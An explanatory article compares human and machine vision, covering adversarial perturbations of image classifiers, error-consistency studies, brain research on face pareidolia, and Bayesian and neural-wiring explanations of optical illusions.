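# How human and machine vision differ, and how small pixel changes exploit the difference

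## How people and networks turn an image into an answer

Human vision and computer vision both start from a pattern of light and end in a judgement about what is there, but they mostly make different mistakes. People see faces in electrical sockets, which psychologists call face pareidolia. They also misjudge the lengths of lines in visual illusions, which are images that look systematically different from what a ruler or light meter would show. The best-known mistake of image-recognition programs drew wide attention in 2013. An algorithm can change a program's answer about a photograph by altering the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

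Both kinds of error depend on the steps between the image and the answer. This section describes how a person and then a program process the same photograph of a dog on a beach.

### The photograph in the eye and brain

The eye takes in the photograph unevenly. Vision is sharp only in the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina that covers about two degrees of the view, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length. Cones, the receptors that carry colour and fine detail, are densest there, and their density falls more than tenfold within a few tens of degrees, according to the review *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*. The brain adds to this unevenness because a large part of the first visual area of the cortex handles only the centre of the view. The eye also has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, because the retina has no receptors there.

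People rarely notice any of this, partly because their eyes keep moving. The eyes jump about three times a second and rest for 200 to 300 milliseconds between jumps (*Eye movements when viewing advertisements*). The brain largely suppresses visual processing during each jump, so a person looking at the dog collects a handful of sharp samples, such as the snout, an ear and some sand. If an experimenter flashes the picture for a fifth of a second, the person gets one glance.

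Signals travel from the retina through a relay station in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. The ventral stream, the most important route for recognising objects, then runs through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. Each neuron along the way responds only to a patch of the view, called its receptive field. *Enhanced HMAX model with feedforward feature learning for multiclass categorization*, which describes a computer model of this pathway, says that receptive fields grow about 2.5 times larger from each area to the next, or about sixteenfold over the three steps from V1 to the inferotemporal cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to short lines at particular angles, while those at the front of the inferotemporal cortex respond to whole objects and faces. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* adds that responses there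 persist when the object shifts position or changes size.

Later areas of the brain also send signals back to earlier ones, so a first guess that the picture holds a dog may affect how the brain handles edges it is still processing. Researchers have not settled how much everyday recognition depends on this feedback. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) cite evidence that recurrent processing (any processing that loops back on itself) helps mainly with difficult images, but they leave open exactly when it helps.

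### The photograph in a classifier

A classifier is a program that takes an image and assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of labels. Software first resizes the photograph, commonly to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness value, so the photograph of the dog on the beach becomes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The classifier has no fovea, so it receives the sand in the corner in as much detail as the dog's eyes.

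Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of very simple arithmetic. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write out a small one in full. Each unit in its middle layer multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

h = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + b

Each unit in the middle layer then squashes its weighted sum, h, into the range from 0 to 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). The output unit does the same with the middle layer's results. Without a nonlinear function like this one, a stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing. Large networks have many more layers and millions of weights, and they often use a different nonlinear function, but the principle is the same. The last layer produces one score per label, and a function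 called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the output is 1,000 probabilities that sum to one, and the network's answer is the label with the highest one.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. For each labelled photograph, the training program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the correct label is "dog" and the network gave it a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69; if the probability was one hundredth, the loss is about 4.6. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers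 the loss and goes on to the next batch of photographs. Through this process, called gradient descent, the network can learn to use any property of the pixels that helps to predict the label, whether or not a person would consider it part of a dog.

The same calculus also works with the weights fixed and the pixels variable. It then yields a gradient, a list of how each of the 150,528 pixel values affects the answer. Many of the attacks in later sections start from this list.

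Networks differ in how they connect their sums. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so its early layers respond to local patterns and later layers combine them. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and, from the first layer on, can combine information from any of them through a calculation called self-attention. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains that the transformer therefore does not assume that neighbouring pixels matter most, but needs more training data and computation. A vision-language model handles images together with text. Systems such as GPT-4V and Gemini answer questions about a picture in words. Researchers also count CLIP as a vision-language model; it scores how well a caption fits a picture, so it can serve as a classifier.

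### What makes a perturbation adversarial

Write x for the list of pixel values and f(x) for the label with the highest probability. Suppose f(x) is correct. A change δ is then an adversarial perturbation within the budget ε (epsilon) if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

and x + δ is still a proper image, with every value between 0 and 1. An attack is targeted if it must produce one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

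‖δ‖ₚ is the Lp norm, a measure of the size of the change. It is computed by raising the absolute change in each pixel value to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest single change increasingly determines the result, and in the limit, called L-infinity, the norm equals the size of that change.

Which of two changes counts as larger can depend on the norm. If every value in the dog photograph changes by 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the L-infinity norm is 8/255, or about 0.03, and the L2 norm is about 12. If a single pixel goes from black to white and the rest stay the same, the L-infinity norm is 1, the largest possible, but the L2 norm is only about 1.7.

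The budget limits how much the pixels can change, as a proxy for whether the picture still looks like a dog on a beach. The definition doesn't mention human perception, so how well the proxy works has to be tested on people.

### The report of 2013 and what came before it

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image, in the L2 sense, that would make a network give that label. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. They showed randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a convolutional network that had recently greatly improved results on ImageNet, labelled correctly, each beside a near-identical copy that it labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness steps.

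The direction of a change affects these networks far more than its size. In the team's tests on handwritten digits, perturbations with an average size of about 0.06 made two small networks, each with two hidden layers, misclassify every digit. The networks were not fragile to every disturbance, since random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either one. Such noise almost never changes an image in a direction that causes errors.

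The other surprise was that perturbations computed on one network often fooled another, even one trained on entirely different examples. In the digit experiments, error rates on the second network ranged from 2% to 87%. Some of the middling rates overstate how well the perturbations transferred. In one pairing, the second classifier got 21.1% of the perturbed digits wrong, but it already got 21.2% of the clean ones wrong.

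The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy's paper, but the idea of computing an input to defeat a classifier is older. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to histories of the field that begin with deep networks. They trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a filter and leave the message readable. Biggio and Corona's evasion paper (2013, reposted online in 2017) already used gradients against neural networks. Its method fixed the largest permitted change and then pushed the classifier's score as far as possible, which is closer to the definition above than Szegedy's formulation is. In its demonstration on digits, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, a figure that anyone would read as a 3 was classified as a 7. Szegedy's team added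 the demonstration that the best image-recognition networks of the day failed in this way on ordinary photographs, under changes that people could hardly see.

### Right equally often, or wrong on the same pictures

The simplest way to compare people with networks is to count correct answers. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, this shows almost no difference, as both scored around 96% in the data that Geirhos and colleagues used. But two students can both get 90% in an exam and miss entirely different questions, which would suggest that they had learned different things.

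Geirhos and colleagues therefore measured error consistency, which asks whether two observers fail on the same images. Some overlap happens by chance. If both observers are right 90% of the time and their errors have nothing to do with each other, they will both be right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. The measure, Cohen's kappa, is the share of the remaining room that they fill:

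κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 91% of the images, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

The most informative test used 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. κ was 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate ventral stream, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Its recurrent loops did not make its mistakes more like people's, but this result from one network leaves largely open what feedback does in a brain.

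*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) points out that two observers with different accuracies cannot reach a κ of 1, however similar they are otherwise, and that κ is zero if exactly one of them is perfect. People were more accurate than the networks in the 2020 experiments, so this may explain some of the gap. The paper also recalculates a later comparison of 52 networks with people, adding margins of error. People still agreed with each other more than networks agreed with people, but many of the differences between networks were too small to distinguish from noise, so a ranking of networks by how human their errors are is not very reliable.

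A stricter test is whether two observers who both mislabel an image give it the same wrong label. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) combined this test with error consistency and sorted distorted images by how hard people found them. Vision-language models most consistently came closest to people. Convolutional networks matched people better than vision transformers did on mildly distorted images, but worse on badly distorted ones. On some mild distortions, several models nearly matched people in their choice of wrong label, but overall no model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. However, only four people saw each kind of distortion, and the vision-language models were versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, which are much older than today's chat systems.

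### What "imperfect perception" can mean

These comparisons score labels, but a wrong label is only one of the things people mean by a failure of perception. Errors of measurement, such as the blind spot, arise where light becomes a signal. Another example is the Mach band, a false strip of extra contrast along the border between a lighter and a darker area, which Yang and colleagues attribute to processing in the retina. Errors of interpretation come later, when the signal is good enough but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. For example, two bars of equal length look unequal when converging lines behind them suggest depth. A wrong label is a mismatch with an answer key, and it can happen without bad eyesight, as when someone sees an alpaca clearly but calls it a llama.

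A classifier that labels the perturbed dog "ostrich" received every altered pixel value exactly, so its error is not in measurement. A person who doesn't notice the alteration has measured the image less accurately but still gives the right answer. Someone who sees a face in a socket has usually measured the socket correctly and, if asked, would label it a socket.

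## Experiments on people: why we see faces in objects

People might see a face in a socket because a fast process responds to anything roughly face-shaped, or because they first recognise the socket and then reinterpret its holes as eyes. The second process takes longer, so the two should produce different brain activity.

Illusory faces affect behaviour. Reviewing earlier experiments, Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025) report in *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* that people find face-like objects faster than ordinary ones, read emotions in them and shift their attention where the "eyes" point, though less strongly than with real faces. Palmer and Clifford (2020) argue in *Face Pareidolia Recruits Mechanisms for Detecting Human Social Attention* that such objects engage the same mechanisms people use to judge what another person is attending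 to.

### The first quarter of a second

In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) paired each of 32 face-like objects with a photograph of the same kind of object, as similar as possible but without a face. They matched the objects because a face-like pepper and an ordinary chair would produce different brain activity even if nobody saw a face in the pepper. They also included 32 human faces. Twenty online raters scored how easily they could see a face in each picture, from 0 to 10. The average scores were 9.96 for human faces, 6.27 for face-like objects and 0.70 for the matched objects.

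The people in the scanners had a different task. They judged whether each picture tilted slightly to the left or right, and were not asked to look for faces. One group underwent fMRI, which shows where the brain is active but blurs events over several seconds. Another underwent MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and can time events to the millisecond but locates them poorly. For both groups, the team trained a decoder, a simple statistical program, to tell from brain activity which kind of picture a person had seen, then tested it on pictures not used in training.

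With fMRI data from 16 people, the decoder could distinguish face-like objects from their partners in two regions that respond strongly to faces, the fusiform face area and the occipital face area. It could not do so reliably in an object-responsive region or a scene-responsive one. The effect was small, with the lower confidence limit for the decoder's accuracy below 51% in both face regions (guessing gives 50%). The negative result in the object region (p = 0.11) doesn't rule out a response to illusory faces there.

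The MEG data from 22 people are a more direct test of whether the brain detects these faces quickly or reinterprets the objects slowly. The decoder was best at telling human faces from objects about 160 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and best at telling face-like objects from their partners at about the same time. Slow reinterpretation should have produced a later peak for the face-like objects. At 160 milliseconds, face-like objects also produced activity more like that for human faces than their partners did. By about 250 milliseconds, their activity had become similar to that for ordinary objects. Human faces produced a second decoding peak at around 260 milliseconds, but face-like objects did not. The decoder could still tell face-like objects from their partners, though much less accurately, for most of the one-second period that the team analysed.

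Simple image features seem to start the process. A model that predicts which regions attract attention matched the MEG data from 85 milliseconds, and a model of how content is spread across the picture matched them from 95. The raters' scores didn't match until 120 milliseconds, but then matched much better than either model. So neither model captures what makes an object look like a face.

The brain's response to the object soon stops resembling its response to a face, which is odd because people go on seeing the face for as long as they look. Wardle and colleagues suggest that the early activity reflects the processing that leads to the misperception, but this does not explain what sustains it.

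### Recordings from inside the brain

Cerrahoğlu and colleagues recorded brain activity in 44 epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The electrodes had 2,695 recording contacts along the underside of the brain, including front parts of the temporal lobe that fMRI captures poorly. The patients saw six pictures a second. Every sixth picture was a human face in some sequences and a face-like object in others, and the rest were ordinary objects. Brain tissue that responds the same way to all the pictures produces a signal that repeats six times a second. A signal that repeats once a second appears only where the tissue responds differently to the sixth picture.

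Of the 182 contacts that distinguished face-like objects, 162 (89%) also distinguished human faces. The other 20 were scattered, with no sign of a region devoted to illusory faces. Only about a fifth of the 753 contacts that distinguished human faces also distinguished face-like objects. At the contacts that distinguished both, the response to face-like objects was only 27% as strong as the response to human faces.

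Each contact records the average activity of millions of neurons, so two separate populations close together could look like one. But the strengths of the two responses were correlated across the shared contacts at 0.66, which is 88% of the highest value that the noise in the data would allow. This makes separate populations less likely.

In the lateral fusiform gyrus, where responses were strongest, the response to human faces began at 126 milliseconds and the response to face-like objects at 136, with overlapping margins of error. This supports the fast account. But the response to face-like objects lasted until about 600 milliseconds, nearly as long as the response to faces. The MEG activity, in contrast, had become object-like by 250 milliseconds.

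The two findings may be compatible. The MEG analysis compared patterns from sensors over the whole head, while the electrode analysis used 39 contacts chosen because they distinguished both faces and face-like objects. Face regions might keep responding while most of the brain processes the image as an object, which would help explain why the face stays visible. But the electrode experiment did not pair each face-like object with a similar object without a face, so part of its lasting signal could come from other differences between the pictures.

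### Eye-like parts and whole arrangements

Neither method shows which part of the picture triggers the response. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) recorded from face cells, neurons that respond more to faces than to other things, at sites in the inferotemporal cortex of eight macaques. The cells responded more to 100 face-like objects than to 100 matched objects. But across 200 face-like pictures, human ratings of how easily one could see a face explained at most about 2% of the variation in a typical site's responses.

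The team then cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, which kept every part but destroyed the arrangement. Human ratings of the face-like objects fell from 7.2 to 1.8. Some raters said they had mentally put the pieces back together. Among those who said they never did, the shuffled pictures scored 0.9, statistically no different from ordinary objects. The monkeys' face cells lost less of their preference. They kept even more of it when the team showed the quarters one at a time and counted only the responses to quarters with the "eyes".

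The table shows the share of the original effect that remained after each change. The effect is the gap between face-like and matched objects, in people's ratings or in the cells' firing. Both gaps are in standard deviations, a measure called d′.

| What the viewer saw | Human ratings | Face cells, central region | Face cells, front region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters shuffled | 15% | 37% | 57% |
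| "Eye" quarters alone | 16% | 75% | 78% |

An egg yolk on its own does not look like an eye to a person, yet the cells respond to it. Sharma and colleagues think they are responding to a generic property such as roundness or contrast. Their evidence is a model fitted to each site's responses to pictures without real or illusory faces. The model still predicted how strongly the site would prefer face-like objects (correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 in the two regions).

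This comparison changes both the species and the measurement, from neurons in monkeys to reports by people. Face cells in both species may respond to parts, with some later stage in people requiring the whole arrangement. Or monkeys may see these pictures differently. Shuffling the quarters of the pictures while recording from human face regions would help to decide between these explanations. Timing may also matter. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes a study in which macaque face cells responded to any object at first and then quickly became selective for faces. Sharma's team averaged over the first 150 milliseconds of each response, which could blend two such phases.

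### Whether monkeys see the faces at all

Monkeys cannot say what they see, so researchers have to infer it. In *Face pareidolia in the rhesus monkey*, Taubert, Wardle and colleagues (2017) used monkeys' tendency to look longer at faces than at other things. Their macaques looked longer at face-like objects than at ordinary ones. According to Discover Magazine, the monkeys also concentrated on the "eyes" and "mouths", and looked at the objects longer than at real monkey faces. That last result is a little puzzling, since a real face should hold their attention longer than a poor imitation. Perhaps the objects were also more novel.

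Studies of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps direct attention to faces, point to the same conclusion. *Cortical and subcortical correlates of emotional expression in face pareidolia* (Wardle, Taubert and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which face-like objects activated the amygdala in macaques. The 2020 paper also cites evidence that damage to the amygdala weakens monkeys' tendency to look towards both real and illusory faces.

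The main objection is that monkeys also like to look at small round things. Face-like objects have plenty of these, so a monkey could stare at the "eyes" without seeing a face. Tests that require an animal to sort pictures avoid this problem, and most have not found that monkeys see faces in objects. In *Assessing the perception of face pareidolia*, Flessert, Taubert and Beran (2023) tested children, rhesus monkeys and capuchins. The monkeys learned to pick out real faces but did not extend the rule to face-like objects. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the 2017 study.

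The evidence that chimpanzees see faces in objects is mixed. *I've just seen a face* (Tomonaga, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees could find face-like objects among other objects, and did worse when the experimenters misaligned the parts, but failed to match face-like objects to real faces. In Tomonaga's new experiment, five chimpanzees practised finding faint faces in visual noise, then chose among patches of pure noise. The patches they chose differed systematically from those they rejected, so they may have been searching for a face. But the same happened after practice with written characters, and a systematic difference need not look like a face.

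Brain recordings haven't settled the matter either. *Face pareidolia minimally engages macaque face selective neurons* (Koyano, Taubert and colleagues, 2025) found only weak responses to face-like objects. *Comparing visual responses in frontal versus temporal cortex macaque face patch neurons* (Gregg, Koyano and colleagues, 2026) also found only weak responses, in four regions of two macaques. Sharma's team did find a preference, but it was small. It averaged 0.30 and 0.53 standard deviations in the two regions they studied, whereas a site had to prefer real faces by more than 1 standard deviation to count as a face site. The two groups may partly be describing similar numbers in different words, although they recorded from different regions. The evidence best supports the conclusion that face-like objects attract monkeys' eyes, and gives much less reason to think that monkeys take the objects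 for faces.

### The price of missing a face

A popular explanation of pareidolia is that missing a real face, such as that of an enemy in the bushes, could be very dangerous, while seeing a false one takes only a moment's attention. Decision theory can be used to calculate how much less evidence we should need before seeing a face, given this difference in harm.

The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that a face is present in 1% of glances and that a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. The evidence in a glance has a likelihood ratio, LR, which is the probability of getting that evidence if a face is present divided by its probability if none is. Before the glance, the odds of a face are 1 to 99, and the evidence multiplies them by LR. (This is Bayesian inference, which also figures in theories of optical illusions.) Reporting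 a face has the lower expected cost whenever

LR × (1/99) × 1,000 > 1, or LR > 99/1,000 ≈ 0.1.

The best rule is therefore to report a face even when the evidence favours "no face" by almost ten to one. At the threshold, the chance of a face is only about one in a thousand, but a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing 1,000 is about as bad as a nearly certain loss of 1. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the evidence would have to favour a face by more than 99 to one.

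For example, suppose the evidence is a single number that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 without a face and on 3 with one. Over 1,000 glances, ten of them with faces, the equal-cost rule misses about five faces and raises about one false alarm. The other rule misses almost none but raises about 230 false alarms. Its total cost is still far lower, at about 350 compared with 5,100.

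People clearly see faces in faceless things less often than the rate of nearly a quarter in this example. The evidence may usually be much better than in the example, or missing a face may not be so much worse than seeing a false one. A third possibility is that the low threshold applies to a first alarm, and later processing cancels most of these alarms before the viewer notices anything. The MEG results fit this last explanation, and Wardle and colleagues describe a broadly tuned detector that favours sensitivity over selectivity.

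### Did evolution set the threshold?

If missing a real face does more harm than seeing a false one, we would expect people to have a broadly tuned face detector. But none of these experiments varied the consequences of a miss, so they don't show why the detector is broad. Raters in the 2020 study scored how easily they could see a face, not whether one was present, so they could give a socket a high score while being certain it was a socket.

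The best support for an inherited bias comes from infants. Tomonaga cites studies in which infant chimpanzees, gibbons and macaques responded to "top-heavy" patterns, with two shapes above and one below. Human infants also prefer face-like arrangements. This early preference for a pattern may well be inherited, but natural selection could have favoured it because it helps infants find their carers, regardless of how much it harms an adult to miss a face.

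Experience also matters. According to Cerrahoğlu and colleagues, children see illusory faces by age three to five, and the tendency grows until late adulthood. We would not expect this growth if the threshold for seeing a face were fixed at birth. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work from their laboratory in which monkeys that saw no faces in their first year did not develop the usual face-selective regions.

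Expectation can also move the threshold within minutes. In an experiment that Tomonaga describes, people who were looking for faces detected the same top-heavy pattern more often than people who were looking for triangles. The formula shows why this is a problem for the cost account. If p is the probability of a face, the threshold is

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If the viewer expects a face 1% of the time and missing one is 1,000 times as bad as seeing a false one, the threshold is about 0.1. It is also about 0.1 if the two errors are equally bad and the viewer expects a face 91% of the time. Researchers therefore cannot tell from how often people see false faces whether the threshold is low because missing a face is worse or because people expect faces more often.

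The results from face cells suggest an explanation that needs neither. A system that learns to detect faces from roundness, contrast and similar properties will sometimes respond to objects that share them, even if missed faces and false ones are penalised equally. Researchers could test this with networks trained on face and object tasks, because the training need not penalise a missed face more than a false one. With people, an experimenter could pay for correct answers about ambiguous pictures and vary the penalty for a miss while holding the share of real faces constant. If people reported more false faces as the penalty rose, this would show that the penalty affects their reports, though not necessarily what they see. Showing that evolution set the everyday threshold in this way would require further evidence, such as a comparison of species for which overlooking a face carries different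 risks.

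## Experiments on people: why optical illusions arise

A viewer who sees a face in a socket can switch to seeing a plain socket. With many optical illusions, the viewer can't switch to an accurate view. Two equal lines, for example, can still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Most people also err in the same direction, and researchers can use this consistent error as a clue to the process that produced it.

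### Four figures

The German sociologist Franz Müller-Lyer published his figure in 1889. It has two horizontal lines of equal length. One ends in ordinary arrowheads, with fins that fold back over the line. The fins on the other line spread outwards, so each end looks like a letter Y on its side. The line with the spread fins looks longer. In an experiment described by Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, the line with arrowheads had to be 28% longer than the other before the two looked equal.

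The best-known explanation, from the psychologist Richard Gregory, is that the visual system interprets the fins as signs of depth. Spread fins resemble the far corner of a room, where the walls meet the floor and ceiling, while ordinary arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building seen from outside. If two edges form equally long images on the retina, the farther one must be longer. On this view, the visual system corrects for a difference in distance even though the drawing is flat.

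Edward Adelson's checker shadow picture shows a cylinder casting a soft shadow across a checkerboard. Square A is dark and in full light, while square B is light and in the shadow. They are exactly the same grey on the page, but B looks much lighter. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the way people interpret shadows and solid objects. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. For example, a dark square that reflects 30% of 100 units of light sends 30 units to the eye, and so does a light square that reflects 60% of 50 units. Viewers seem to allow for the shadow and judge each square by the share of light it reflects.

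In the Kanizsa triangle, three black disks each have a wedge missing, and the gaps face one another. People see a white triangle lying on top of three whole disks, with sharp edges that run across blank paper. The usual explanation is that the visual system treats the gaps as places where something covers the disks. The edges do not have to start in the eye. *Illusory Contours over Pathological Retinal Scotomas* (De Stefani, Pinello and colleagues, 2011) found that people with macular degeneration could judge the curve of such an edge where it crossed a damaged patch of retina. Oddly, earlier studies had found that people with normal sight did not see these edges across the natural blind spot.

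Akiyoshi Kitaoka's rotating snakes are rings of small coloured patches that repeat in the order black, blue, white, yellow. Most viewers see the stationary rings turn slowly in the direction of that sequence. The colours matter little, since a version in black, dark grey, white and light grey works nearly as well. In *Rotating Snakes Illusion*, Atala-Gérard and Bach (2017) measured the effect by physically rotating a wheel of snakes until observers said that it stood still. The illusory rotation was about one degree per second.

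The leading explanations of the snakes illusion start from eye movements. In *Microsaccades and Blinks Trigger Illusory Rotation in the “Rotating Snakes” Illusion*, Otero-Millan, Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2012) asked eight people to stare at a dot between two snake wheels and hold down a button whenever the wheels seemed still. Even during a steady stare, the eyes make tiny jumps called microsaccades. These were more frequent before the wheels seemed to start turning than before they seemed to stop. The difference disappeared when the team showed similar wheels that really did start and stop, so the jumps were not simply a reaction to seeing motion. The finding counts against an earlier theory that the eye's slow drift between jumps drives the illusion.

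### Many scenes fit one image

Three of the four figures suggest the same explanation, which goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s. An image alone never determines what is in front of the viewer. Equal greys in an image can come from different paints under different light, and equal lengths on the retina can come from objects of different sizes. The visual system therefore has to combine the image with expectations about which scenes are common, and what people see is its best guess.

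The Bayesian reasoning that the last section applied to faces makes this precise. It multiplies how likely a scene was beforehand (the prior) by how likely that scene is to produce this image (the likelihood). In the Kanizsa triangle, suppose that each disk's gap could point in any of 36 directions. Three unrelated disks would then form one particular triangle in only one of 36 × 36 × 36 = 46,656 arrangements, whereas a triangle lying on top of the disks would always produce that arrangement. A viewer who initially considers a covering triangle a thousand times less likely than three cut disks should still end up favouring the triangle by more than 40 to 1. The figure of 36 is invented, but the reasoning holds for any large number of directions.

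This argument is a little too easy to make, because one can usually think of a prior that would explain a known illusion. The account is more convincing where it yields numerical predictions that experiments could have contradicted, and the best-developed case is motion.

### Why faint patterns seem slow

Faint grey stripes seem to drift more slowly than bold stripes moving at the same speed. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explain this by assuming that the visual system's measurements of speed are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion.

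Let m be the measured speed and v the true one. Assume that measurements scatter around v in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that speeds in the world form a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σₚ. (Negative values are motion in the opposite direction.) The probability of v given m is then proportional to

exp(−(m − v)² / 2σ²) × exp(−v² / 2σₚ²).

The most probable speed is the value of v that makes this product largest. Taking the logarithm, differentiating and setting the result to zero gives (m − v)/σ² = v/σₚ², and so

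perceived speed = m × σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ²).

The fraction is always below 1, so the estimated speed is lower than the measured speed, and more noise lowers it further. In the model of Weiss and colleagues, halving the contrast doubles the effective noise. With a prior standard deviation of 2 and a measured speed of 3 degrees per second, the formula gives the following results.

| Contrast | Noise (σ) | Fraction | Perceived speed |
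|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Half | 2 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Quarter | 4 | 4/20 = 0.2 | 0.6 |

The direction of the effect matches what people report. The effect may also help explain why drivers tend to speed up in fog, which lowers the contrast of everything outside the car.

The same two assumptions also explain errors of direction, which is better evidence for them than the slowing alone. When a straight edge moves behind a small window, we can see only the part of its motion at right angles to the edge, so many true motions fit what we see. When a thin, slanted rhombus slides sideways, its sides are nearly parallel, so almost the same set of motions fits each side. If the rhombus is faint, the preference for slow speeds favors the slowest of these motions, which is diagonal. The sides of a fat rhombus differ more in angle, so together they nearly determine its motion.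 Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint rhombuses ranging from thin to fat, and all three saw the thin ones move diagonally and the fat ones almost horizontally. The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of σ to σₚ, and no value of it would have predicted the opposite.

The model fits other speed data less well. In the table, halving the contrast once cuts the apparent speed to about 63% of its original value (1.5/2.4), and halving it again cuts it to 40% of that reduced speed (0.6/1.5). In the experiments that Weiss and colleagues set out to explain, the effect depended on the ratio between two contrasts and hardly at all on how strong both were, so each halving should reduce the speed by about the same proportion. The discrepancy is smaller with the values the team fitted to the data than in this example, but it remains. It shrinks further if the model uses each person's perceived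 contrast, which another group measured separately, instead of the contrast on the screen.

An older experiment found that when stripes flicker past more than eight times a second, faint ones look faster than bold ones. This would be a bigger problem for the formula, which cannot produce the effect at any setting. But the researcher who reported it later failed to reproduce it with a forced-choice test, in which observers had to say which pattern was faster, and concluded that his first method had probably misled him. Weiss and colleagues accept that conclusion, which favors their model, though a forced choice is also the better test.

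Weiss and colleagues had no independent measurement of how common slow motion is on the retina. They chose the bell curve around zero because it made the mathematics manageable and fitted what people perceived, and they adjusted the free number by hand for each experiment. *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception* (Stocker and Simoncelli, 2005) describes the earlier agreement with human data as qualitative and offers a refined model that also accounts for how judgements vary from trial to trial. Weiss and colleagues suggest a good test. If each person has a fixed ratio of noise to prior, those who most underestimate the speed of faint stripes should also make the largest errors in judging direction.

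### Explanations that start from the wiring

Other accounts rely less on assumptions about the world and more on how the visual system is wired. The simplest is lateral inhibition. Many neurons in the early visual system are excited by light in one place and suppressed by activity next to it. Suppose that each cell's output is its own input minus a fifth of the input to each of its two neighbours, and that the input steps from 10 to 20 at an edge. Far from the edge, the outputs are 6 on the dark side and 12 on the light side. The last dark cell has one bright neighbour, so its output drops to 10 − 2 − 4 = 4, and the first light cell's output rises to 20 − 2 − 4 = 14. This produces an extra-dark and an extra-light strip along the edge, as in the Mach bands described earlier, without any guess about the scene.

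Similar contrast effects must contribute to the checker shadow, because the light square B has darker neighbours and the dark square A has lighter ones, but they don't need to be the whole explanation. A shadow dims a square and its neighbours together, so much of its effect is removed in the response of a cell that responds to local contrast. The wiring of such cells may be how the visual system corrects for shadows, as proposed in the inference account.

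Efficient coding gives a reason for such wiring. The optic nerve has limited capacity, and neighbouring points in most scenes have similar brightness, so sending every value in full would be wasteful. A code that emphasises differences transmits more new information. Yang and colleagues trace the idea to Horace Barlow's 1961 work and suggest that edge detection and exaggerated contrast are shortcuts of this sort, with illusions as a by-product. Whereas a Bayesian observer makes the best guess about the scene, an efficient code makes the best use of a limited channel, so its signals can still mislead the system that receives them.

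Predictive coding is closely related to the Bayesian account, although the two are often presented as rivals. In this theory, higher visual areas send predictions to lower ones, which send back only the errors. According to Discover, the neurophysiologist Eiji Watanabe favours predictive coding partly because PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video, also registered motion in the rotating snakes. In the stripes example, suppose the estimate v starts at zero and rises as long as the error against the measurement, (m − v)/σ², exceeds the error against the expectation, v/σₚ². At full contrast it stops at 2.4, where both errors equal 0.6. Repeated correction has produced the same estimate as the Bayesian account. In such a case, reports of what people see cannot distinguish the two theories, so researchers would have to look for the error signals in the brain.

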